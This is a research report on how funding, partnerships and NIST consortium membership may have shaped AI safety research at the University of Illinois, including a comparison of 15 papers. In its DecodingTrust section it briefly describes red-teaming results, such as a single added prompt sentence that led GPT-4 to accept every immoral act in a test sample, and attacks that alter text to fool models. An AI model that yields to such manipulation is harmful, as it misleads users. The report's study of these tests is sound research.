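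Some of the institute's early research was on security. Its 2022–23 report, *IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute*, lists a publication on AccShield, a protected computing environment for machine learning hardware. Gang Wang and his co-authors studied how an attacker could plant a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in a program that detects malicious software. Bin Hu, an electrical engineer who later received one of the Amazon grants, co-wrote a paper on neural networks whose robustness can be certified.

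Lav Varshney also worked with the institute, helping to lead a project that used AI to study the effects of climate change, including on crop yields. That work was separate from his group's membership in the federal AI safety consortium, so counting it as IBM funding for AI safety would be misleading.

IBM has more say in choosing projects than the other two sponsors claim in their calls for proposals. At least two of its experts review each proposal, along with research leaders from both IBM and Illinois. They look mainly at technical merit, but IIDAI told applicants for 2026 that "alignment with IBM priorities is a key factor" in the final decision. Projects last two years, and second-year funding depends on whether the work still matches those priorities. A researcher who wanted to pursue an unexpected safety problem halfway through would therefore have to persuade IBM that it mattered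 to the company.

The institute's current priorities are a computing platform for AI, quantum computing combined with supercomputers, and new algorithms. Safety is not among them, although a researcher might fit security work into the first. Funding recipients must accept a master research agreement, which applicants can request from the institute. IBM's rights over results and publication are unconfirmed, but the company may well share rights to some inventions. One of the institute's early aims was to create joint intellectual property through patents, and its cloud and AI researchers made five invention or patent disclosures in 2022–23.

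In 2022, the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute gave about $6.5 million to faculty at seven universities for research on using AI to protect information and critical infrastructure. Illinois led six of the projects, according to Seidlitz (2022).

### Foundation grants

Foundations choose which subjects to support, though they usually have no AI product to sell. Schmidt Sciences funded Li and Kang through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, originally called AI Safety Science. According to Schmidt Sciences, Li planned to use her grant to build a virtual environment in which red-teaming algorithms automatically test AI systems and agents.

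A developer might hesitate to fund the part of her project on how much model access is needed for evaluations, since outside testers could turn out to need more than the developer wants to give. The amounts of both grants are unconfirmed.

Kang also lists support from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the co-funder of NSF's safety programme. The amount and purpose of this support are unconfirmed.

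The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave Li a two-year, $75,000 fellowship in 2022, according to Illinois News Bureau's *Bo Li named 2022 Sloan Research Fellow*. The foundation chose 118 researchers that year for their creativity and achievements, and gave them the money to further their research. Li's award is probably the Sloan fellowship that DecodingTrust acknowledges.

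## The membership agreement: Illinois in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute Consortium so that companies, universities and other organisations could help it work out how to measure whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The Illinois member is the Information and Intelligence Group, Lav Varshney's former group, not Bo Li's lab. Members pay to take part under the agreement NIST offered in December 2023, and Illinois receives no research money through its membership.

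### How the group joined

The Grainger College of Engineering announced the membership on 14 May 2024, but dated it to 8 February, the day NIST established the consortium, and described the group as a provisional member. NIST's list of the first members, dated 7 February, doesn't include Illinois. NIST marked five other organisations on that list as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, so provisional status doesn't explain the omission. The group may have joined a day too late to be included. It appears on the list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026.

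NIST lists some universities, such as Berkeley, as a whole and others by a single unit. Purdue's entry is for its Governance and Responsible AI Lab, and Illinois's is for Varshney's former group.

Varshney was on the National Security Council staff in 2022 and 2023 and contributed to national and international AI policy, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Varshney Named Inaugural Director of Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute* (2025). In the Illinois announcement he said he looked forward to contributing to public policy, but neither he nor the college described a project.

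### What NIST asked members to contribute

NIST set out its plans for the consortium in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice appeared on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI that gave NIST several new tasks. The consortium was to help with those tasks and with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which gives general guidance on assessing the risks of AI systems.

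Each member would contribute expertise in at least one of many listed areas, including AI safety, red teaming, fairness, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also offer models, data, infrastructure, or space for workshops and visiting researchers.

Much of the planned work was close to research at Illinois. NIST wanted benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, guidance on red teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning, and test environments. It also wanted tools for authenticating digital content and a better understanding of how people make sense of AI in different settings. DecodingTrust and HarmBench would have been relevant to the first two aims, but their Illinois authors worked with Li. Varshney's interests include information theory, AI ethics and AI policy, so his group could have contributed in other ways.

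Applicants had to send NIST a letter of interest stating their intended role, their expertise and any products, data or services they would use. Illinois's letter would be better evidence of the group's plans than the college's announcement, but the letter's contents are unconfirmed.

Membership is weak evidence of the quality of a group's research. NIST accepted applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and warned that it might not use everything they offered.

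### The terms of the December 2023 agreement

Most members join by signing a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA). NIST posted an "evaluation copy" of the consortium's version, which shows the terms it offered in December 2023. No signed Illinois agreement is available for comparison. Illinois may have negotiated changes or signed a different kind of document, since NIST can make a separate agreement with organisations that aren't legally allowed to enter into a CRADA.

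Members pay $1,000 a year, a small sum for a university and much less than the $75,000 a year that Capital One's centre at Illinois offers for a single project. The time researchers spend on the work is likely to be a larger commitment than the fee.

NIST does not pay consortium members, so a group has to fund its consortium work from its university's budget or other sources. NIST therefore has no grant to withdraw if it dislikes what a group says or does, which puts the group in a stronger position than a professor whose doctoral students depend on a sponsor's annual renewal.

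Members do the consortium's work in working groups, and NIST makes the final decisions about them. A member that wants a group to study a particular risk can't require it to do so. DARPA similarly defined the problem in GARD, though it paid its researchers.

**Publication.** Members must withhold the results of consortium work until the consortium publishes them collectively. This rule probably protects NIST and the other members from someone releasing an unfinished test that readers mistake for an official one. It is a disadvantage for academics, because a doctoral student who needs a published paper before applying for jobs would have to wait for a very large group to decide. In its founding notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Joint publication is compatible with that promise only if the consortium eventually publishes the results.

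**Inventions.** Members give inventions from the consortium's work to the public. Under an ordinary CRADA, a company can often negotiate an exclusive licence to an invention from the joint research. The consortium's stricter rule makes sense for a method of measurement, which is of little use as a common standard if one member can charge the others for it or withhold it. IBM's institute at Illinois, by contrast, set out to create patents.

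The agreement excludes national-security testing of specific models. For example, a member could help develop a general method for testing whether models give dangerous advice about biology, but under this agreement it couldn't join NIST in testing a named company's model for such advice.

NIST arranges such tests directly with developers. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Consortium membership therefore doesn't give Illinois researchers access to these companies' unreleased models.

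These restrictions apply only to consortium work. Varshney's group could still publish or patent the results of its other projects, and the agreement does not affect papers by Li or Kang. The boundary may be less clear to a researcher who works on similar questions in both settings. For example, a student can publish a bias test developed with a federal grant but has to wait to publish a version developed in a consortium working group.

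### The revision of March 2025

NIST sent members a revised agreement in early March 2025, less than two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. According to B&T, an Australian trade magazine that credits the story to WIRED, the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added the aim of reducing "ideological biases". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases in AI models related to gender, race, age or wealth. B&T also reports that the revision dropped a reference to tools for tracking misinformation.

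Biometric Update, another trade publication, reports that NIST instructed scientists who work with the AI Safety Institute to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which would go further than shortening a list of desired skills. B&T's description is easier to reconcile with the founding notice, which lists all three terms among the areas of expertise that NIST wanted. Both accounts are second-hand, and Biometric Update may also have relied on WIRED, so their agreement on the three terms is not independent confirmation.

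The revision was part of a wider change. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's order to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. She added that NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, although it had faced such tensions before.

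It is unconfirmed whether Illinois signed the revised agreement, which changed only what NIST wanted from consortium members. Even if Illinois did sign, the revision did not prevent anyone there from studying fairness with other funding.

### The new name and the six task groups

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It said the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations and would continue some of its previous work. The new priorities were measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of AI developed in the United States.

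NIST's wording supports the press reports about the change in direction. In 2023 NIST wanted measurements that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". Its technical goal in 2026 was nearly the same, a new science of measurement with proven methods that work at large scale. But the stated purpose was now to "promote the development and use of AI". NIST attributed the change partly to a 2025 executive order and to America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

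NIST divided the work among six task groups:

| Task group | What NIST wants from it |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in NIST's existing ARIA programme |
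| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritised account of the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
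| Chemical and Biological Security | A place to share methods of measuring AI capabilities relevant to chemical and biological security |

The first group's "zero drafts" are thorough preliminary texts sent to the private organisations that write technical standards. A university researcher in this group could therefore have years of influence over how companies test their products, without having a say in any particular company's test.

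BENGAL is a collaboration with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. NIST wants it to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its subjects have a lot in common with DecodingTrust's tests of privacy and robustness. Although BENGAL has the word "bias" in its name, NIST doesn't mention unfair treatment of people by race or gender in its description of the project.

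The consortium still does some safety work under the new priorities. The second group deals directly with risks, and NIST is restarting the last group, which was part of the original consortium. It is unclear which of the six groups, if any, Illinois has joined.

The reorganisation was the first news of the consortium for some time. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made its work hard to follow.

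In July 2026, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities should "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening. Whether they did is unconfirmed. NIST updated the membership list in October, so it was at least still administering the consortium.

How independent the Commerce Department's work on AI will remain is also somewhat uncertain. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Judging by its name, CAISSI may be a successor to CAISI, but how the two are related and whether the request affects the consortium are unconfirmed.

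### Who may take part and what they may say

Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but had to sign an amendment to their agreement. By late July, NIST had sent drafts to all the original members whose agreements were still active. It is unclear how much of the 2023 agreement the amendment kept, including the fee and the rules on publication.

Only an organisation that is a legal entity can join, so the university presumably signed for Varshney's group. The agreement must name each person who takes part, even informally or briefly, including people who help with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. Someone new can't start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. If Li or Kang wanted to advise the Illinois team on a consortium project, the university would have to add them first.

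The amendment also limits what members can say publicly about the consortium. NIST supplies a short statement that the member is collaborating on a new science of measurement to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service. Members may not go beyond this text, and NIST says it will "take appropriate action" if they do.

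They can also share anything NIST has published. A member who wants to publish something else, such as an opinion article, must first send the draft to NIST for review by its public affairs staff.

The required statement is partly meant to prevent companies from presenting their membership as government approval of their products. Universities have to follow the same rules. Illinois's 2024 announcement, in which Varshney called his group "a perfect fit" for the consortium, goes well beyond the permitted wording. Under the amended agreement, the college would need NIST's approval to issue it.

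These restrictions make the membership unusually hard for outsiders to assess. If an Illinois researcher were drafting a section of a testing standard today, the university could not freely announce it, and the 2023 terms would also delay publication of the results.

### Varshney's departure

Stony Brook announced in June 2025 that Varshney would become the first director of its AI Innovation Institute. The appointment took effect on 1 August, according to Long Island Business News' *Lav Varshney named director of AI3 at Stony Brook*.

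Varshney couldn't take the consortium membership with him, because individuals are not eligible to join. Stony Brook is not on either of NIST's lists, although the 2026 list includes Albany and Buffalo, two other campuses of the State University of New York. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where he had an appointment in June 2025, is a member, so it could name him as one of its participants, but there is no sign that it has.

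It is unclear who, if anyone, has succeeded Varshney as leader of the Information and Intelligence Group, or how much of the group remains. He was advising ten doctoral students when Stony Brook announced his appointment, and some of them may have stayed at Illinois. There is no known record of a specific contribution by the group to the consortium's work, but this is only weak evidence that it made none, because NIST has published so little about what any member did.

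The October 2026 list is weak evidence that someone at Illinois has kept the membership going. In its instructions for the amendment, NIST told members not to sign if the document named an outdated principal investigator, the person responsible for the member's work. If Illinois's listed investigator was Varshney, who had been gone for about a year, the university needed to name someone else before signing.

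The list has about 190 entries, far fewer than the 280 or more organisations that had belonged to the consortium, even though NIST had been inviting new members since May. NIST most likely removed organisations that had not signed the amendment or whose agreements had expired. If so, Illinois must have signed, since it is on the list. But NIST doesn't explain how it compiled the list, so Illinois could also be there because nobody had ended its original agreement.

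### Illinois's research partners on the 2024 and 2026 lists

Four of the institutions that worked with Illinois researchers on DecodingTrust have also belonged to the consortium at some point:

| Organisation | 7 February 2024 | 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Information and Intelligence Group | Not listed | Listed |
| Microsoft | Listed | Listed |
| University of California, Berkeley | Not listed | Listed |
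| Stanford University | Listed, through three of its units | Not listed |
| Center for AI Safety | Listed | Listed |

Stanford's three units in 2024 were its institute for human-centred AI, its Center for Research on Foundation Models, and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. NIST gives no reason for Stanford's absence in 2026. New York University, Princeton, the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Southern California are also no longer on the list, so the cause may not be specific to Stanford. Some may have objected to the new terms, but they could equally have missed an email or been waiting for their lawyers to approve the amendment.

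Both lists include several companies that Illinois researchers have worked with or received money from, including OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and IBM. Capital One and Virtue AI, which Li co-founded, are on neither list, although Virtue AI reportedly worked with NIST.

The consortium lets AI developers help write the methods that others will use to evaluate their products. Their technical knowledge is useful, but they also have a commercial interest in tests that their models can pass. NIST has the final say over the working groups, so it can limit the developers' influence, and university members could provide another check if they participate actively.

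Shared membership is weak evidence that two organisations worked together. A member might join one of the six task groups and never meet the people in the others, and NIST's lists don't show which group each member belongs to. The joint papers are much better evidence that Illinois researchers worked with Microsoft, Berkeley, Stanford and the Center for AI Safety.

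## Comparing the ties with the risks studied

There are four ways an outside partner could affect which risks Illinois researchers study. A funder can define the threat model in its call for proposals. A developer can limit what researchers measure by restricting their access to its models. Co-authors can bring questions and datasets from their earlier work. A duty to report flaws can delay results or keep part of them private. The Illinois evidence is fairly good for access and co-authors but much weaker for funders and reporting duties.

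### Evidence for each kind of influence

GARD is the clearest case of a funder trying to set the threat model, because DARPA specified what attackers could know and which kinds of data the teams had to protect. Whether these requirements changed what Li's lab did is less clear. Li told Seidlitz that her ultimate goal in the project was to define the threat model more precisely, which suggests that DARPA had not already settled it.

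DecodingTrust tests robustness partly with attacks carried over from one model to another, an interest of DARPA's GARD program. But the team had no access to GPT-4's parameters, and some of its members had already used such attacks for AdvGLUE in 2021. DARPA's interests, OpenAI's restrictions and the researchers' own habits could each explain the choice of tests, so that choice isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

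The effect of limited access is easier to see. To test how the GPT models handled unfamiliar text, Wang and colleagues needed text unlike the training data, but OpenAI had not published that data. They judged existing datasets unsuitable and made their own by rewriting 872 sentences from film reviews in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and Romantic poetry. On one biblical version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 94% to 83%, and GPT-3.5's from 89% to 63%. Rewriting can blur a sentence's meaning, as automatic changes often did in AdvGLUE, so it may account for some of the drop.

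The privacy test had a similar problem, because researchers would need the training data to fully separate memorisation from guesswork. The team asked the models for about 3,300 email addresses from the Enron archive. Given five examples from the same email domain (the part after the @ sign), GPT-4 gave the correct address up to 48% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the examples came from other domains. The team took these results as evidence that the model had memorised the archive, but a model that knows the domain can sometimes work out an address from the person's name. The researchers used a version of the data without addresses in Enron's standard format, which makes guessing harder but doesn't rule it out.

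In both cases the team still studied the risk, and the lack of access mainly weakened the conclusions. Lack of access could have a larger effect on questions that outside researchers cannot study, such as how GPT-4 arrives at a harmful answer, but there would be no record of the research that wasn't done.

The best evidence on reporting duties comes from Kang's group, which told OpenAI about its study of software flaws before publication and agreed to keep the prompts private. The agreement limited what the group published. Fang and colleagues don't say how long they waited to publish, so there is no evidence that it affected the timing. The federal consortium's rule that members must withhold results until joint publication could cause longer delays, but no Illinois paper is known to have come from the consortium.

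### Where DecodingTrust's test material came from

The influence of co-authors is the easiest to trace because a paper has to cite the datasets it uses. The table covers the tests in the main text of DecodingTrust.

| Area | Main existing sources | Co-authors who helped build them | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts (unfinished sentences) | None | 33 instructions meant to provoke toxic replies; 1,200 harder prompts |
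| Stereotype bias | None | — | 1,152 prompts on 16 stereotypes and 24 groups of people |
| Deliberately altered text | AdvGLUE | Boxin Wang, Xu, Cheng, Li | AdvGLUE++, with attacks developed on newer open models |
| Text unlike the training data | SST-2 (film reviews); RealtimeQA (news questions) | None | Reviews rewritten in other styles |
| | MMLU (exam-style questions) | Hendrycks, Mazeika, Song | |
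| Misleading examples in the prompt | SNLI-CAD, MSGS and HANS (language puzzles); SST-2 | None | Examples with hidden triggers or false patterns |
| Privacy | Enron emails | None | Invented personal details; 17 privacy phrases and 8 private events |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (everyday acts) | Hendrycks, Song | Prompts and excuses meant to mislead the model |
| | Jiminy Cricket (scenes from text adventure games) | Hendrycks, Mazeika, Song, Li | |
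| Fairness | Adult (census data on income) | None | Test sets with different imbalances between groups |

Co-authors had helped build four of the 12 existing sources. The team used those four in three of the eight areas, and in two of these, deliberately altered text and machine ethics, it used no other existing sources. Hendrycks, the paper's only author from the Center for AI Safety, had worked on both ethics datasets, so his involvement probably made the paper more likely to cover ethics. But he was also at Berkeley, as was Song, so it would be wrong to credit the choice to the Center alone.

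The team may have had other reasons to include ethics. TrustLLM, a set of tests that another group released in 2024, also covers it. But it could have followed DecodingTrust's example, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the team would have chosen ethics without Hendrycks.

Tests using the co-authors' datasets still exposed weaknesses in GPT-4. Given an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 4% of a sample of 200 immoral acts from ETHICS. After the team added a sentence telling it that every reaction could count as "not wrong", it accepted all 200. On the older AdvGLUE examples, GPT-4 appeared to be the most robust model yet tested, with an average accuracy of 78%, but its accuracy was only 56% on the new examples that the team developed using Alpaca.

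The team also reused its members' methods, which a list of datasets would not show. Li had helped invent TextBugger and SemAttack, two of the five methods used to alter text in AdvGLUE++. SemAttack was the most effective method for text developed on two of the three open models. It may be a better method, but its inventors were also most likely to know how to use it well.

For fairness, the team took a standard public dataset and used a measure that Li's group had used before. Let $Y=1$ mean that a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. The measure, base rate parity, is

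$$b_P = P(Y=1\mid A=1)-P(Y=1\mid A=0).$$

A $b_P$ of 0 means that men and women in the data are equally likely to have a high income, and 1 means that every man and no woman has one. Wang and colleagues put 32 example people in the prompt and raised $b_P$ among them from 0 to 1. The gap between the rates at which GPT-4 predicted high incomes for men and for women grew from 0.10 to 0.28, even though the test set was balanced. The measure made this experiment possible, so a co-author's earlier research can affect what a paper finds even when the dataset comes from elsewhere.

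People outside the author list also influenced the study. Jie Huang, Hanyin Shao and Kevin Chang, also Illinois researchers, had prepared the version of the Enron data that the team used, along with several of the prompts. For toxicity, the team followed the approach of HELM, a large Stanford benchmark led by Percy Liang, and scored the replies with Perspective API, an automated tool from Google. The team thanked Liang in the acknowledgements for discussing the paper and giving feedback. The team therefore relied on Google's tool to determine what counted as toxic in a study of a competitor's models, though researchers already commonly used the tool.

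### Fifteen papers compared

The table below lists 15 papers with at least one Illinois author. Nine are papers described earlier that test a particular risk or group of risks, and one is Li's Amazon-funded paper on private connections. The other five are earlier papers of Li's that DecodingTrust cites, picked to cover a range of risks:

- *TextBugger* (2019) is about altering text to fool commercial and research systems.
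- *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced the game dataset.
- *SemAttack* (2022) is about altering text while keeping its meaning.
- *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) is about reducing toxic output through further training.
- *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) is about proving limits on how unfair a model can be.

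A dash means that the information is unconfirmed.

| Year | Paper | Main risk | Funder | Outside partners | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TextBugger | Altered text | — | Zhejiang and Lehigh universities | Full weights and public APIs |
| 2021 | AdvGLUE | Altered text | — | Microsoft, Zhejiang University | Full weights |
| 2021 | Jiminy Cricket | Immoral acts by game-playing agents | — | Berkeley | Full weights |
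| By 2022 | Paper on private connections | Privacy | Amazon | — | Queries to a service |
| 2022 | SemAttack | Altered text | — | Microsoft | Full weights |
| 2022 | Detoxifying language models | Toxic output | — | Nvidia | Full weights |
| 2022 | Certifying distributional fairness | Unfair predictions | — | ETH Zurich, UC Santa Cruz | Full weights |
| 2023 | DecodingTrust | Eight areas | NSF, DARPA, NASA, Amazon, eBay and others | Microsoft, Stanford, Berkeley, Center for AI Safety | Public API; full weights of open models |
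| 2023 | Removing GPT-4's protections | Loss of safeguards | — | OpenAI, Stanford | Fine-tuning |
| 2024 | HarmBench | Harmful requests | — | Center for AI Safety, Berkeley, Microsoft | APIs and full weights |
| 2024 | One-day vulnerabilities | Hacking by agents | — | — | Public API |
| 2024 | AIR-Bench | Requests that break laws or company policies | — | Stanford, Berkeley, Virtue AI | Text replies |
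| 2024 | Tamper-resistant safeguards | Loss of safeguards | — | Center for AI Safety, Berkeley, Gray Swan AI | Full weights |
| 2025 | CVE-Bench | Hacking by agents | — | US AI Safety Institute | Public API |
| 2026 | Red teaming for AI agents | Failures of agents under attack | — | Other founders of Virtue AI | — |

The seven papers before DecodingTrust are about misleading text, privacy, fairness, toxicity and ethics. Most of the seven after it are about people misusing a capable model, or whether safeguards can prevent this. Over the same period, Microsoft partnered less often, and Virtue AI and the Center for AI Safety appeared as partners.

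This comparison can't show that the new partners caused the change. The sample is small and chosen by hand. Twelve of the papers are Li's and three are from Kang's group. None are by Singh, Zhang or Varshney, so the sample underrepresents neural network verification. Five of the seven earliest papers were included because a paper about language models cites them, which favours research on text over research on images.

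The funder column lists a specific, confirmed funder for only two of the papers. Many of the others probably had public or company funding, and their acknowledgements may well list the source. Until someone compiles that information, the sample provides almost no evidence about whether particular funders are associated with research on particular risks.

The access column is more informative. In all but one of the papers from before 2023, the researchers had the models' parameters. After that, researchers increasingly tested closed commercial models through an API.

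### Li's research before GARD

Funders may choose people who already work on the risks they care about. In that case, a match between a researcher's topics and a funder's interests would not be evidence that the funder influenced the research.

Li's record supports this explanation. She and her co-authors presented TextBugger at a security conference in February 2019, the month DARPA opened GARD to proposals, so they must have finished it before anyone had GARD money. The sticker attacks on road signs came even earlier, since DARPA probably used them as an example in its announcement. Seidlitz also describes the GARD project as a continuation of years of work by Li and her students.

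The award's effect on the lab's later research is less certain. DARPA made text optional for GARD teams and excluded privacy, yet Li's group published on both during the programme, as well as on fairness. This suggests that GARD did not determine the lab's whole agenda, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as more research on images than the lab would otherwise have done. Counting all of Li's papers by type of data before and after the award could help test this, but the date of the award is unconfirmed.

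The company awards fit the same explanation. Capital One funded a harder version of a benchmark that Kang's group had already built, and Facebook could choose from 134 proposals. Comparing the later research of Facebook's 10 winners with that of the unsuccessful applicants would be a good test. If both groups kept to their old subjects, the money probably changed what few of the winners studied.

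Even then, funders could affect the field. Li planned to use her NSF early-career award to add two doctoral students, who would train in robustness and might make careers in it. If funders consistently pick researchers with certain interests, then even if no one changes subject, those researchers train more students and publish more papers, and the field shifts toward their interests.

Awards can also encourage a researcher to continue with the same work. Li told Seidlitz that each of her awards had given her "confidence in the direction that I'm working on". A polite remark about prizes is weak evidence, but it describes a real kind of influence that would not show up in a comparison of topics before and after an award, because the topic would stay the same.

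### The field's move to language models

The other main rival explanation is that the whole field changed subject at about the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers with no ties to OpenAI, Microsoft or the Center for AI Safety also had obvious reasons to study it.

In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) sorted all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology, by the kind of trust problem each addressed. A paper could count under more than one heading. The workshop published eight papers in 2021 and 41 in 2026.

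| Subject | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| Fairness and bias | 5 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| Explainability | 9 | 5 | 15 | 29 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Ethics and safety | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Privacy | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

The number of robustness papers rose from none in the first two years to six in 2023, the year DecodingTrust appeared. Ethics and safety papers grew from 11% of the workshop's papers in 2023 to 22% in 2026. Gupta and colleagues also found a broadly similar mix of subjects in about 2,000 papers from four major language technology conferences. The move towards safety and misuse in the Illinois sample is therefore roughly what one would expect from the field as a whole, and the Illinois ties are not needed to explain it.

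Li, however, was already working on altered text in 2019 and 2021, before the workshop had published any papers on robustness. The field's move better explains why her group turned to chatbots and their safeguards than why it first became interested in attacks.

The workshop figures cover only eight papers in each of the first two years, so a zero could easily be due to chance. AdvGLUE collected 14 existing methods of attack, so other researchers were clearly active in the area by 2021. One author labelled the papers by hand, two language models labelled them independently, and the author then decided the disputed cases. The initial agreement between the author and the models was only moderate for ethics and safety (a kappa of 0.53 for the better model), which makes the growth in that category less certain.

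The comparison is also not fully independent of Illinois. Gupta and colleagues based their categories partly on DecodingTrust, an Illinois paper, so Illinois research affected how they counted the field's interests. Nine of the 13 researchers on Gupta's paper work at Amazon or Meta, both of which have funded Li. And if companies and government agencies influenced research across the whole field, they would have influenced Illinois too, so a match between Illinois and the field cannot rule out influence. It only makes it less likely that anything particular to Illinois's own partners shaped its research.

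### Flaws in GPT-4 and a Microsoft co-author

DecodingTrust is the best evidence that company partners do not suppress unfavourable findings. It criticised GPT-4 even though Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Microsoft researchers co-wrote the paper.

Wang and colleagues also used Microsoft's own products as an example. To explain why leaks during a conversation matter, they pointed out that office software had begun to use GPT models to process people's documents, which often contain private information, and cited a news report about Microsoft adding ChatGPT's technology to Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft would presumably have objected to this example if it had wanted to keep its products out of the discussion.

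These facts make it unlikely that Microsoft had and used a veto over embarrassing findings in this project. They are much weaker evidence against milder influence, such as a request to change the wording. The paper compliments OpenAI on the "considerable efforts" behind GPT-4's low toxicity under ordinary prompts, but that is a fair description of the result and can be explained without pressure.

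If a company discouraged a project at the start, a study of published papers would also miss it, and company partnerships would look more tolerant of criticism than they are. A list of research proposals that Microsoft declined would be better evidence, but no such list is public.

Microsoft also had little reason to suppress this paper, because the product check let the company reassure customers. A paper reporting a serious product flaw that Microsoft couldn't quickly fix would better test whether it suppresses research, but none of the 15 papers reports such a flaw.

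### Risks that rarely appear

Truthfulness was the workshop's largest subject, with 38 of the 144 papers, but none of the 15 papers is mainly about it. DecodingTrust comes closest, with a test on recent news in which the best answer was often "I don't know". GPT-4 declined to answer 73% of the questions and GPT-3.5 36%. When GPT-4 did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

None of the papers covers explainability either, and none is mainly about persuasion, job losses or the effects of relying on a chatbot for months.

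The way the sample was chosen is a simpler explanation for these gaps than the partners' influence, though a company may not want research on how its product changes people's behaviour. All the papers in the table are by Li and Kang, who are mostly interested in security. Other Illinois groups may study the missing subjects. Capital One, for instance, paid for a project by Gang Wang and Huan Zhang that tests whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, which is close to explainability.

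Some gaps probably have practical causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they mostly tested conversations of one or two rounds, and recommended research on longer conversations, on several attackers working together, and on particular fields such as law and education. A fixed set of short prompts is much cheaper to run and easier for others to repeat than a long conversation, so a team with no industry or government partners might have left out the same things.

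The sample has one paper mainly about fairness, from 2022, though DecodingTrust and AIR-Bench cover it in part. Government priorities have moved away from the subject. NIST removed fairness from its list of desired skills when it rewrote the consortium agreement in March 2025. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, writes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the change began earlier. At the November 2023 workshop where NIST began to plan the consortium, she asked for all of its working groups to consider problems such as bias and discrimination. She says that this did not happen, and that a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

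Oduro argues that governments now direct research towards threats to the state and away from harms such as discrimination, while public research money is already shrinking. Her example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and said it would not focus on bias. She is an advocate writing an opinion piece, and she doesn't measure what researchers study. The workshop had six or seven fairness papers a year from 2023 to 2026, though their share fell as the workshop grew.

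NIST's rewritten agreement and its choice of working groups probably did not cause the gap at Illinois. The consortium paid nobody, and the one fairness paper in the sample predates it. Han Zhao, whose research includes fairness between groups, won two NSF awards in 2025. The small number of fairness papers in the table is therefore weak evidence of a shortage at the university.

### Outside influence across AI research

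Larger studies can show how common company ties are, which a sample of 15 papers can't. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, they found that more than half of those working on AI whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. This showed that the opportunity for influence was widespread, but not that funded faculty chose different subjects. The comparison with tobacco is more an argument about motives than a measurement.

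Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured a different kind of dependence in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, while companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By the time of DecodingTrust, an Illinois researcher who wanted to study the most capable models almost had to study a company's product, with or without a formal partnership.

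Both studies are dated, since they describe the field before chatbots became a large business. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, deals more directly with which risks researchers study. The team started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 about safety and reliability. They compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities, which did not include Illinois.

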